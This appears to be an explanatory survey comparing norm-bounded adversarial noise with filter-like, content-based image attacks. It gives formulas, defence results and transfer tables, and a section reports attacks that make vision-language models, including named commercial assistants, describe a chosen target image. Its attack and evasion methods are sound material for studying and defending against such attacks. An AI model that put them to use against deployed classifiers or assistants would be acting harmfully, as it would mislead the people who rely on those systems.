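# Adversarial images that imitate photo filters: content-based changes compared with small, norm-bounded noise

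## Two ways to alter an image so that a classifier errs

An image classifier is a program, usually a deep neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "macaw" or "street sign". An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong while people still see the same thing in it. Most research concerns noise spread across the picture and too weak for a viewer to notice. A smaller body of work makes visible changes that resemble ordinary photo editing, such as recolouring a wall, darkening a scene or sharpening edges. Its proponents hold that these filter-like changes are more likely to fool classifiers the attacker has never examined, withstand defences better, and can look natural if made with care.

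### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each label. Most work in this area uses ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels, so the classifier outputs 1,000 logits.

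Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, write out the remaining steps. A function called softmax turns the logits z_1 to z_D into probabilities,

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_D)),

and the classifier returns the label with the highest one. With three labels and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities come to 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the label depends only on which logit is largest. An attacker in this example has to close a gap of two between the top logit and the runner-up, and many attacks work directly on that gap.

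In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples with gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the classifier's error, and how fast the error would rise, so the attacker can adjust all the values at once. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Shamsabadi and colleagues use untargeted attacks because targeted ones generally need larger distortions and more time.

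### Access and success

An attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute a gradient. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, except perhaps the ability to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test a system against the worst case.

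In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box attackers who search using the target model's scores from those who get only its final label and those who never query it. Attackers who never query the target craft the image on a model of their own and hope that it also misleads the target. The model used for crafting is the seen classifier ("surrogate" in much of the literature), and any other model on which the attacker then tries the image is an unseen classifier (the "victim").

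The success rate of an attack is the share of altered images for which the classifier's prediction changes. The transfer rate is the same figure measured on an unseen classifier. Papers count successes slightly differently. Wang and colleagues count every altered image whose predicted label differs from the true one, which gives the same figure only if the classifier labelled all the originals correctly. An attack's robustness to defences is its success rate once a defence is in place, such as compressing the image before the classifier receives it. Elsewhere in the field, "robustness" nearly always describes the classifier, and higher robustness then means that attacks succeed less often.

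A high success rate can also overstate how effective an attack is. ImageNet has labels for 130 breeds of dog, and some of its other labels are near-synonyms, such as "screen" and "television". A change from one terrier breed to another counts as much as a change from a terrier to a teapot, unless the experimenters group similar labels first.

### Measuring a change in pixels

The usual way to say how much an image has changed is an l_p norm of the pixel differences. If x is the original and x' the altered image, then

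‖x − x'‖_p = (|x_1 − x'_1|^p + |x_2 − x'_2|^p + …)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of all the changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. Two further cases have definitions of their own: l_0 counts how many values changed, by whatever amount, and l_infinity is the largest single change. A grey image of only four pixels is enough to see that they disagree:

| Change to the four pixels | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
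|---|---|---|---|---|
| +40, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| +10, +10, +10, +10 | 4 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The two changes are the same size under the l_1 norm. The single bright dot is smaller under l_0, and the even shift is smaller under l_2 and l_infinity.

Papers often divide pixel values by 255, so a limit of "8/255" in l_infinity means that no value may change by more than 8 levels. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses that limit for the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020). Studies of transfer have allowed larger changes. Wang and colleagues still treat 16/255 as common practice, but according to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), recent work has moved to 8/255 and even 4/255 because 16/255 has become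 relatively easy for strong attacks.

### Norm-bounded and content-based perturbations

A perturbation is the change that turns the original image into the adversarial one. Shamsabadi and colleagues sort perturbations into two classes. For a norm-bounded perturbation, the attacker caps or minimises the l_p norm to try to keep the change imperceptible. A content-based perturbation is based on properties of the image, such as its colours, objects or edges, with no cap on how much a pixel may change.

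The FilterFool paper's list of norm-bounded attacks includes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and its iterated form BIM, which limit l_infinity; DeepFool, which works with l_2; and SparseFool, which alters only a few pixels and keeps l_1 small. Its list of content-based attacks includes the hue-shift attack that Hosseini and Poovendran published in 2018, which other papers call SemanticAdv or SemAdv; ColorFool, which recolours regions according to what they depict; EdgeFool, which strengthens fine detail; and FilterFool itself, which trains a small network to imitate a chosen photo filter.

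The FilterFool paper argues that the size limit makes norm-bounded attacks less effective against defences and on unseen classifiers. Content-based attacks avoid this limit but may produce visible distortions, such as unrealistic colours. FilterFool is meant to prevent these distortions by staying close to the look of a familiar filter. Because these claims come from a paper that introduces a competing attack, they need to be checked against measurements.

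The two classes could also overlap in principle. "Norm-bounded" describes the size of a change and "content-based" describes where its shape comes from, so an attacker could follow the content of an image while staying within a pixel limit. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, mention work of roughly this kind, in which attackers who want to alter few pixels first learn which regions hide distortion best. Shamsabadi and colleagues avoid the overlap by using "content-based" only for changes without a limit on intensity.

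### Unrestricted adversarial examples

A wider term, "unrestricted adversarial example", is also in use, and for years it had no exact meaning. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing with human raters whether altered images look untouched, supplied a formal definition. It starts from an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right. The attacker applies a transformation T that no l_p limit on the pixels characterises, and obtains x' = T(x). The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

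1. The label that people most often give to x' is the one they most often give to x.
2. The classifier gives x' some other label.
3. People rate x' about as real as untouched images: |E[R(x')] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a human rating of how modified an image seems, E is the average and Δ is a tolerance fixed in advance.

In their own study, Fazlija and colleagues used a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real") and set Δ at 0.2. The starting assumptions prevent an attacker from claiming success by leaving alone an image the classifier already had wrong, or by pushing the classifier from one valid label to another when a picture shows two labelled objects. The third condition compares altered images with the collection the originals came from, not with an ideal natural photograph. ImageNet pictures are often old, low in resolution and oddly lit, so an altered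 image may share those quirks without penalty.

The third condition is so strict that all six attacks Fazlija and colleagues tested on human raters failed it. Taken literally, the definition would exclude images that the literature routinely calls unrestricted. Most authors use the term more loosely, for any adversarial example not defined by an l_p limit on pixel changes. This looser sense is more practical for comparing attacks because it leaves open whether people notice the changes.

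"Unrestricted" and "content-based" mean different things, although Fazlija and colleagues put both words in a single heading. "Content-based" describes a change to an image, whereas "unrestricted adversarial example" describes an image that has misled a classifier. Recolouring a wall is a content-based change whether or not it changes the classifier's label. Some unrestricted adversarial examples involve no recolouring or sharpening. An attacker can rotate a picture by a few degrees without regard to what it shows. An attacker can also encode the picture into the compact internal representation of an image generator, alter it there and decode the result. Some of these attacks obey an l_p limit, but the limit applies to the internal representation and does not cap changes to the pixels. Some attackers generate the whole image from scratch, which the formal definition leaves out because there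 is no original to compare with.

### A darkened photograph

Gamma correction, a standard brightness adjustment, shows how far pixel distance can stray from visible damage. It rescales each pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, raises it to a fixed power and scales it back. With an exponent of 2, a value v becomes 255 × (v/255)²:

| Value before | Value after | Change in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
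| 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 128 | 64 | 64 |
| 192 | 145 | 47 |
| 255 | 255 | 0 |

Shamsabadi and colleagues write the exponent as 1/γ, so this is γ = 0.5 in their notation. It is one of their target filters, the ordinary operations whose look an attack imitates.

A pixel at 64 moves by 48 levels, which is six times a limit of 8 and twelve times a limit of 4. On an even patch of that grey, the l_1 and l_2 norms of the change are also six times those of noise that shifts every pixel by 8. Yet the photograph just looks darker. Black and white don't change, and lighter pixels stay lighter than their neighbours, except in the deepest shadows, where rounding merges a few levels.

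The l_p norms measure the size of the pixel changes but not their arrangement. Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes from place to place in a picture. A clear sky that pales towards the horizon has low spatial frequency, as does the soft shading on a wall. Fur, small print and film grain have high spatial frequency because neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Noise that adds 8 levels to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next has about the highest spatial frequency an image can hold. The gamma change varies slowly wherever the photograph does, and it jumps only where the photograph already has an edge. Randomly shuffling the gamma change's pixel differences would leave every l_p norm the same but turn the smooth darkening into heavy grain.

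The arrangement of the changes also matters for defences. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, which removes isolated specks but leaves an evenly darkened wall as dark as before. This is one reason to expect filter-like changes to survive simple clean-up steps. The same reasoning does not count against every norm-bounded attack, because some attackers deliberately confine their noise to low frequencies, as Duhme and colleagues note.

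### Pixel distance and human eyes

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small l_p distance is necessary for two images to look alike, and whether it is sufficient. They show that it is not necessary, using 32-by-32-pixel images of a dog and a horse that other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated. The animals are still easy to recognise, but at least 3,010 of each image's 3,072 values have changed, and the largest change is at least 87 per cent of the full scale. The darkened photograph is another example.

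To test sufficiency they recruited 399 people online and asked them to label small images. One group had untouched images, a second had adversarial images meant to mislead only the classifier, and a third had images at a similar distance from the originals that the experimenters had designed to mislead people too. For l_0 they used handwritten digits and for the other norms CIFAR-10, whose images show animals and vehicles. The participants' average accuracy was as follows:

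| Norm and size of change | Untouched | Altered to mislead the classifier | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_infinity, 0.1 of full scale | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the l_0 result, changing a few well-placed pixels turns one digit into another. The other rows are weaker evidence today because their distances exceed current limits. A change of 0.1 is about 26 levels, over three times the 8 that RobustBench allows on the same image collection, and an l_2 distance of 6 is twelve times its limit of 0.5. Sharif and colleagues grant that lower thresholds might make it impossible to mislead people. Their evidence that a small distance can hide a large visible change is therefore firm for l_0, but the question remains open for the other norms at today's stricter limits. The failure that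 matters for filters is the opposite one, a large distance with little visible damage, and it does not depend on any threshold.

People may label an image correctly and still notice that something is off. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured how strong a change had to be before people noticed it. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. The changes included noise from two standard attacks and simpler patterns, such as scattered red dots, a central box, or a shift of every pixel value towards mid-grey. The researchers excluded inattentive participants, leaving 42 of 68.

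No l_p norm matched perception, since people noticed different changes to the same photograph at different distances. On the macaw, the median participant noticed attack noise at an l_2 distance of about 1,049 but the whole-image shift only at about 4,402, roughly four times as far. On the cat, changes to 288 red values became visible at a median of 62 levels when the values were scattered and at 37 when they were around the eyes. At equal strength, those two patterns have the same norm for every p, so no choice of p can account for the difference. The 3-norm came closest, though with wide scatter. SSIM, a structural similarity score that compares brightness, contrast and structure and that many attack papers report, also failed to match perception.

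These findings partly favor filter-like attacks, because people tolerated a larger total change when it was uniform. On the panda, they noticed a shift of the whole picture at a median of 9.5 levels, compared with 6 levels for the same shift inside a central box, perhaps because the box has a visible border. But the gamma example has a change of 48 levels, and anyone who could flip between the original and the darkened photograph, as these participants could, would see the difference at once. A viewer who has never seen the original may have no reason for suspicion, since the darkening does not look like damage. Sen and colleagues did not test that situation, and their results come from only three photographs.

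Pixel norms are still the default, partly from habit. Sen and colleagues found that about half of 27 well-cited attack papers that used them did so because earlier papers had, and none of the others gave evidence for the choice. There are also better reasons to use these norms. Croce and colleagues regard resistance to small l_p changes as necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier, and they chose limits small enough that the true label should stay the same. A fixed limit also gives attackers and defenders the same precisely defined set of permitted images, so defenders can train classifiers against it and researchers can rank attacks of equal size.

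## Small bounded noise against defences and unseen classifiers

The case for filter-like attacks rests largely on comparisons with a few older norm-bounded attacks, mainly FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. All three need the classifier's gradients, so they are white-box attacks on the seen classifier and black-box attacks without queries on any other.

### How the three attacks work

FGSM starts from a loss J(x, y), a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the label y. The usual choice is −log p_y. In the earlier example with three labels, the loss is 0.14 for the label at 86.7 per cent and 4.14 for the one at 1.6 per cent. For an untargeted attack, y is the current label, and the attacker makes a single move to raise its loss:

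x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(x, y)).

The gradient ∇_x J has one entry for each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and shifts every value by ε levels in that direction. An l_infinity limit applies to each value separately, so shifting one value less would not allow a larger shift in another. If the classifier were linear, the loss would rise by ε times the sum of the entries' absolute sizes, so tiny changes add up. If shifting any one value by one level adds only 0.00001 to the loss, shifting all 150,528 values by 8 levels adds about 12.

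The attacker can target a chosen label t by subtracting the step instead of adding it, which lowers J(x, t). The least-likely-class version, LL-FGSM, targets the label with the lowest probability.

Real networks are not linear, so one long step can miss. BIM, the basic iterative method, takes short steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

x_(n+1) = clip(x_n + α · sign(∇_x J(x_n, y))), with clip(v) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, v)).

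The clip function keeps each value within ε of the original and inside the valid range. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, and one that started at 250 must stay between 242 and 255. Shamsabadi and colleagues describe BIM with steps of one level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps when ε = 8. A value reaches the limit if its gradient always has the same sign, but ends up near where it began if the sign keeps flipping. BIM may therefore use much less of the allowed change than FGSM does.

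DeepFool has no cap and looks for the smallest l_2 change that works. With only two labels, let M(x) be a score that is positive for one label and negative for the other, so that M = 0 marks the decision boundary. The attacker treats M as a straight slope around the current image and steps to the nearest point where that slope reaches zero:

x_(n+1) = x_n − (M(x_n) / ‖∇M(x_n)‖_2²) · ∇M(x_n).

For example, an image of two pixels might have a score of 6 and a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5. The step is −(6/25) × (3, 4), or (−0.72, −0.96). It is 1.2 long and brings the score to 6 − 2.16 − 3.84 = 0, which is the boundary. Because a network's boundary curves, the attacker repeats the step a few times and then stretches the total change slightly to cross it. With a stretch of 2 per cent, the changed image in this example is 1.224 from the original and 0.024 past the boundary. When there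 are many labels, the attacker moves toward the closest boundary.

### Four defences

Three of the defences in these tests clean the image before the classifier receives it. Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits. Eight bits give 256 levels, while three bits give eight levels about 36 apart. Rounding to these levels removes most small changes but enlarges the few that cross a rounding threshold. For example, if noise raises a value from 100 to 108, both values round to 109 and the noise disappears. But if noise raises a value from 90 to 98, the difference grows from 8 to 36, because 90 rounds down to 73 and 98 rounds up to 109.

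The median filter removes isolated specks, as the previous section described, but it affects dense noise differently. On a flat grey patch, FGSM leaves nearly every value either ε above or ε below the original. The middle value of a 3-by-3 window is then also ε too high or too low, so the noise stays the same size, but its sign at each pixel now follows the majority in the window rather than the gradient. A 2-by-2 window can cancel the noise entirely, because the filter averages the two middle values, and one can be ε too high while the other is ε too low.

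JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a mixture of spatial frequencies and rounds the amount of each frequency. It rounds high frequencies most coarsely because viewers notice their loss least. Lower quality settings round all frequencies more coarsely.

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the image. The defender makes adversarial images during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Formally, the defender looks for network weights w that minimise the average over the training images of

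max J_w(x + δ, y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε,

and uses an attack such as BIM to approximate the maximum.

### Results on 3,000 photographs

Shamsabadi and colleagues tried several norm-bounded attacks on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three for each label. They crafted images on ResNet50, a network with 50 layers, and tested them on its 18-layer relative ResNet18 and on AlexNet, an older and simpler design. The success rates were:

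| Attack, crafted on ResNet50 | ResNet50 (seen) | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| SparseFool | 99.0% | 16.7% | 17.6% |
| BIM | 100% | 12.7% | 3.7% |
| LL-BIM | 100% | 17.3% | 9.7% |
| P-FGSM | 100% | 23.3% | 17.2% |
| LL-FGSM | 85.0% | 48.3% | 41.4% |

LL-BIM is a version of BIM that targets the least likely label. P-FGSM also takes many steps, despite its name, and targets a label picked at random from the less probable ones.

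Only the first column is white-box. Transfer also depends on which network the attacker starts from. LL-FGSM images crafted on AlexNet misled ResNet50 in only 26.6 per cent of cases. Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro observe in *ColorFool* that images crafted on a stronger classifier transfer better to a weaker one than the other way round.

The next table gives the success rates on ResNet50 itself after each clean-up step. The attacker had full knowledge of the network but did not plan for the defence.

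| Attack | No defence | 7 bits | 3 bits | Median 3×3 | JPEG 100 | JPEG 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 36.2% | 37.1% | 34.2% | 36.4% | 37.7% |
| SparseFool | 99.0% | 71.4% | 38.6% | 22.6% | 32.8% | 31.2% |
| BIM | 100% | 87.0% | 52.7% | 46.5% | 83.7% | 40.2% |
| LL-BIM | 100% | 100% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 99.7% | 37.5% |
| P-FGSM | 100% | 100% | 60.1% | 44.3% | 99.8% | 34.2% |
| LL-FGSM | 85.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% | 68.8% | 83.9% | 68.2% |

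In the ColorFool tests, BIM started from 87.3 per cent on ResNet50, not 100, so its 87.0 per cent at 7 bits may reflect a weaker batch of images rather than any effect of the defence. The FilterFool text gives 50.9 per cent as BIM's lowest rate after median filtering, but that figure is for the smallest window, and the table beside it gives 46.2 per cent for the largest.

Results at strong settings are hard to interpret because the defences also damage the photograph. With a single bit per colour, every attack is counted as successful more than 92 per cent of the time because little of the picture remains. DeepFool's success rate also rises from 30.4 per cent after the smallest median-filter window to 41.2 per cent after the largest, which suggests that the filter itself causes some of the errors.

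A defender can also use the same three filters to detect adversarial images. In the ColorFool tests, Shamsabadi and colleagues compared the classifier's probabilities before and after filtering and flagged any image for which the change exceeded a threshold, set so that 5 per cent of clean images would be wrongly flagged. With ResNet50 classifying photographs of places people might consider private, only 1 per cent of DeepFool images and 5 per cent of BIM images escaped detection.

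For the fourth defence, Shamsabadi and colleagues took images crafted on the ordinary ResNet50 and tested them on a ResNet50 adversarially trained with BIM. The success rates of DeepFool and the FGSM variants fell below 20 per cent. This tests transfer as well as the defence, because the images were crafted on a different network.

In one of the ColorFool tests, the attacker worked directly on the defended network, a 110-layer ResNet for the small CIFAR-10 images. Its defence combined adversarial training with a training loss that keeps the labels further apart inside the network. BIM's success rate fell from 96.9 to 50.0 per cent, and DeepFool's only from 85.5 to 66.5 per cent. DeepFool has no cap on the size of its changes, so it can make a larger change when a defence pushes the boundary further away. Its success rate therefore means little unless the size of the change is also reported.

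### Why small noise fails

The defence table suggests that different attacks have different weaknesses. Reducing an image from 8 bits to 7 changes each value by at most about one level, which nobody would notice, yet it undoes nearly two thirds of DeepFool's successes. DeepFool stops changing an image just past one network's decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push the image back. This small margin also makes the images less likely to fool other networks. If ResNet50's boundary lies 1.2 units away in some direction and ResNet18's lies 1.5 units away, a change of 1.224 units crosses the first but not the second. ResNet18 may also be most vulnerable in a different direction.

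Reducing LL-BIM images to seven bits or compressing them with JPEG at quality 100 barely lowers their success rate, so they lie well past the classifier's decision boundary. JPEG at quality 50 cuts the rate to 37.5 per cent. This fits Shamsabadi and colleagues' explanation that such noise has high spatial frequencies, which the filters remove first. Dang and Matsui (2020), in *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, report that blurring works against small perturbations but not larger ones. Their evidence is thin because they used only a few photographs of their own.

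Adversarial training works against FGSM and BIM because they can only pick images within the norm limit, and the defender has trained the classifier to label images in that set correctly. Any new attack under the same limit has to pick from the same set. The darkened photograph from the previous section lies far outside the limit, although defenders can also train against filter-like changes.

### The limit or the stopping point

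Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute poor transfer to the limit on the l_p norm, citing DeepFool's transfer rates of 7.1 and 1.8 per cent. But DeepFool has no such limit. Its changes are small because it looks for the smallest one that misleads ResNet50, and an attacker who wanted transfer could make them larger.

A norm limit does not by itself make an attack fragile. LL-FGSM obeys a strict cap, yet in the same tables its success rate is 48.3 per cent on ResNet18 and 41.4 per cent on AlexNet, both unseen classifiers. After JPEG compression at quality 50, its success rate is still 68.2 per cent, four fifths of the original, while BIM's drops to 40.2 per cent. On the seen classifier, LL-FGSM is the least successful of the six attacks.

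Minimality cannot fully explain poor transfer either, because LL-BIM goes well past the boundary and still transfers at only 17.3 and 9.7 per cent. The usual explanation is that the attack overfits. With every new gradient, the attacker fits the noise more closely to quirks of one network that another does not share. Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest this in the ColorFool paper as a possible reason for BIM's poor transfer. The version of BIM they describe there also stops as soon as the seen classifier errs, which would make its noise nearly as minimal as DeepFool's.

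Wang and colleagues compared single-step FGSM with an iterated version (I-FGSM) at a fixed limit of 16/255. FGSM images made using ResNet50 misled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 54.6 per cent of the time and Inception-v3 32.8 per cent of the time. I-FGSM reached only 36.5 and 17.7 per cent on these networks, although it misled ResNet50 itself far more often than FGSM did (99.6 against 49.2 per cent). They interpret this as overfitting. But I-FGSM took ten steps of 1.6 levels, so a value could reach the limit of 16 only if its gradient never changed sign. FGSM moves nearly every value by the full 16, and this larger total change may also explain some of its advantage.

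A second evaluation makes the overfitting account less certain. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, again at 16/255, and let each attack run until it converged. Its baseline, which it calls PGD, follows the same rule as BIM. It transferred from ResNet50 to VGG-19 at 72.7 per cent and to Inception-v3 at 43.6 per cent, about twice the rates of I-FGSM in the other benchmark. The two studies used different photographs and partly different networks, so the number of steps may not account for the whole gap. Still, a plain iterated attack under a norm limit can transfer well, and BIM's 12.7 per cent on ResNet18 reflects how the testers ran it more than it reflects norm limits in general.

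### Bounded attacks built to transfer

Attackers who want their noise to fool unseen classifiers have changed how they compute the gradient but kept the same limit on the noise's size. The simplest change is to add momentum. The attacker adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones and uses the sign of that sum to choose the direction of the next step, so the direction flips less often.

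Translation invariance asks for noise that still works when the image shifts by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow. Because shifting an image roughly shifts its gradient too, the attacker can instead blur one gradient with a fixed kernel W:

x_(n+1) = clip(x_n + α · sign(W ∗ ∇_x J(x_n, y))).

Blurring the gradient also makes the noise smoother, which leaves less fine detail for a filter to remove. In the ColorFool tests, blurring roughly doubled the rate at which BIM's attacks on ResNet50 transferred to other classifiers, from 12.3 to 23.5 per cent for ResNet18 and from 8.7 to 17.6 per cent for AlexNet.

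An attacker using a surrogate ensemble crafts the image on several seen classifiers at once, averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. Noise that exploits a quirk of only one of these networks has little effect on the average.

Wang and colleagues tested all of these at 16/255. ViT and Swin in the table below are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and differ greatly in design from ResNet50. DiffPure is a defence that adds random noise to the image and then removes it with an image generator, which is meant to remove the adversarial noise as well.

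| Attack | ResNet50 (seen) | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained network | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% | 15.8% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
| With momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Momentum and translation invariance | 97.8% | 15.3% | 19.0% | 41.7% | 32.3% |
| Momentum, four seen classifiers | 99.4% | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% | 20.6% |
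| OPS | 99.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

Translation invariance helped mainly against the defence and lowered transfer to Swin, as one would expect if its benefit comes from smoother noise. The ensemble helped most on undefended classifiers. OPS, the best attack in the benchmark's main comparison of input transformations, combines gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the image. It uses one surrogate and the same 16/255 limit as I-FGSM, yet it raises the transfer rate on ViT from 7.5 to 90.6 per cent, so transfer under this limit depends heavily on the method.

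Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, explicitly link frequency to transfer. After each step they split the noise into spatial frequencies, much as JPEG does, and discard those that matter least to the seen classifier's prediction. They report an average gain in transfer of 11.7 per cent, and higher rates after JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. They reason that these defences preserve the important parts of a picture, which is where the remaining noise sits. However, to compensate for the discarded frequencies, their formula gives the new attack a pixel limit three times that of the baseline. The comparison is therefore not quite even, and some of the gain may come from the higher limit.

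Adversarial training resists the noise better than the filters do, but the raw error rates overstate the noise's effect because they include mistakes the classifiers also make on untouched photographs. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, one adversarially trained network erred on 22.2 per cent of the originals and 22.1 per cent of the PGD images, and another on 18.6 per cent of both. The transferred noise had no measurable effect on either. A rate just below 20 per cent, like those in the FilterFool test, may therefore reflect little or no effect of the attack. However, PGD raised the error rate of a third such network from 23.0 to 61.2 per cent.

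Attackers can get past this defence too if they choose the right surrogate. RFA, one of the attacks in the study, crafts its noise on an adversarially trained network. One version reached 62.0 and 53.4 per cent on the two networks that PGD had left unaffected, and 69.4 per cent against DiffPure, compared with 13.1 per cent for PGD. All of these are black-box results with noise kept within 16/255.

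The study also disputes some of the claimed progress. Diverse inputs, a 2019 attack that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, beat later attacks when all used the same number of image copies per step. Earlier papers had often given the newer method more copies. Better transfer also came with more noticeable changes to the image. Almost all the transfer attacks scored worse than PGD on five measures of image similarity, although all had the same pixel limit.

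### Vision-language models

Recent work has moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in words. The attacker usually wants the model to describe a chosen target image instead of the one it receives, which makes the attack targeted.

*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) tests a white-box attack on vision-language models. These models convert an image into a sequence of internal vectors, one for each small region, and pass them to a language component. The attack adjusts the pixels until each vector resembles the one that the target image produces at the same position. It counted as a success only if the model's answers named the target's main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there. With a limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded for 38.2 per cent of image pairs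 on the open model Qwen3-VL. On video, it succeeded for 35.9 per cent of pairs with a limit of 1/255.

Zhang and colleagues did not require their noise to transfer or to survive compression, so these figures measure only what an attacker with full access can do. The video noise is also fragile because it covers only the frames that the model samples, and sampling at a different frame rate would select clean ones.

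They also ran an older attack that optimises the pixels for one particular answer. Its success stayed at about 24 per cent as the limit rose from 4/255 to 16/255, while the new attack's success rose to 72 per cent.

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tested black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot access the victim model's internals. They crafted noise on a set of open image encoders, which turn pixels into internal vectors, and then showed the altered images to the victim models. They contributed a small network that supplies a good starting pattern for existing gradient attacks to refine. A judge model compared the victim's caption of the altered image with its caption of the target image, and a similarity of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as success. With five encoders and the new starting pattern, the attack succeeded on 36.8 per cent of ImageNet pairs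 with GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7 per cent with Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. The starting pattern raised the average over the three models from 48.8 to 53.2 per cent.

These attacks had a limit of 16/255, and they succeeded much less often under a smaller one. With three surrogate encoders and a random start, the same gradient attack had an average success rate across six open models of 61.6 per cent at 16/255, but only 22.5 per cent at 8/255. The starting pattern raised the rate at 8/255 to just 25.4 per cent. The norm limit therefore does hinder an attacker without access to the target, although it cannot explain why DeepFool fails.

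## Recolouring the whole image or chosen regions: the hue-shift attack, ColorFool and Natural Color Fool

People recognise a car whatever colour it is. Psychologists call this shape bias, the tendency to go by shape more than other features when naming an unfamiliar object. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) reasoned in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* that an attacker could therefore change a picture's colours as much as necessary, as long as the shapes stayed intact. Their hue-shift attack recolours the whole picture. Researchers who built on it have mostly tried to keep the colours believable.

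### One shift for every pixel

The attack describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead of red, green and blue. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which runs from red at 0 through yellow, green, blue and magenta, and back to red at 1. Saturation is colourfulness, from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid colour. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue levels and represents brightness.

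The attacker adds one number, δ_H, to the hue of every pixel and another, δ_S, to every saturation:

x*_H = (x_H + δ_H) mod 1
x*_S = min(1, max(0, x_S + δ_S))
x*_V = x_V

"Mod 1" means that a hue pushed past 1 starts again from 0. Hosseini and Poovendran apply the same hue and saturation shifts to every pixel, because separate random shifts for each pixel would cover the picture in visible noise. They look for a pair of shifts that changes the classifier's label while keeping the size of the saturation shift, |δ_S|, as small as possible, because large saturation shifts turn a photograph grey or garish.

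The search is random and needs no gradients. On try i, counting from 0 to at most 999, the attacker draws δ_H from the whole range 0 to 1 and δ_S between −i/1000 and i/1000. The first try therefore changes only the hue, and by try 100 the saturation can move by up to 0.1. The attacker runs the classifier on each result and stops as soon as the label changes. This is a query-based black-box attack because it uses only the label, and the "seen" classifier is the one being queried.

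A shift that suits one object can ruin another. The following table moves three colours halfway round the wheel (δ_H = 0.5) and leaves saturation alone:

| Object | Red, green, blue before | Red, green, blue after |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 224, 172, 140 | 140, 192, 224 (pale blue) |
| Clear sky | 135, 206, 235 | 235, 164, 135 (salmon) |
| Grey wall | 128, 128, 128 | 128, 128, 128 |

A viewer would accept a car in either colour but knows roughly what colour skin and sky should be. Keeping the HSV value fixed also does not fully preserve perceived brightness. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 255, but blue looks much darker.

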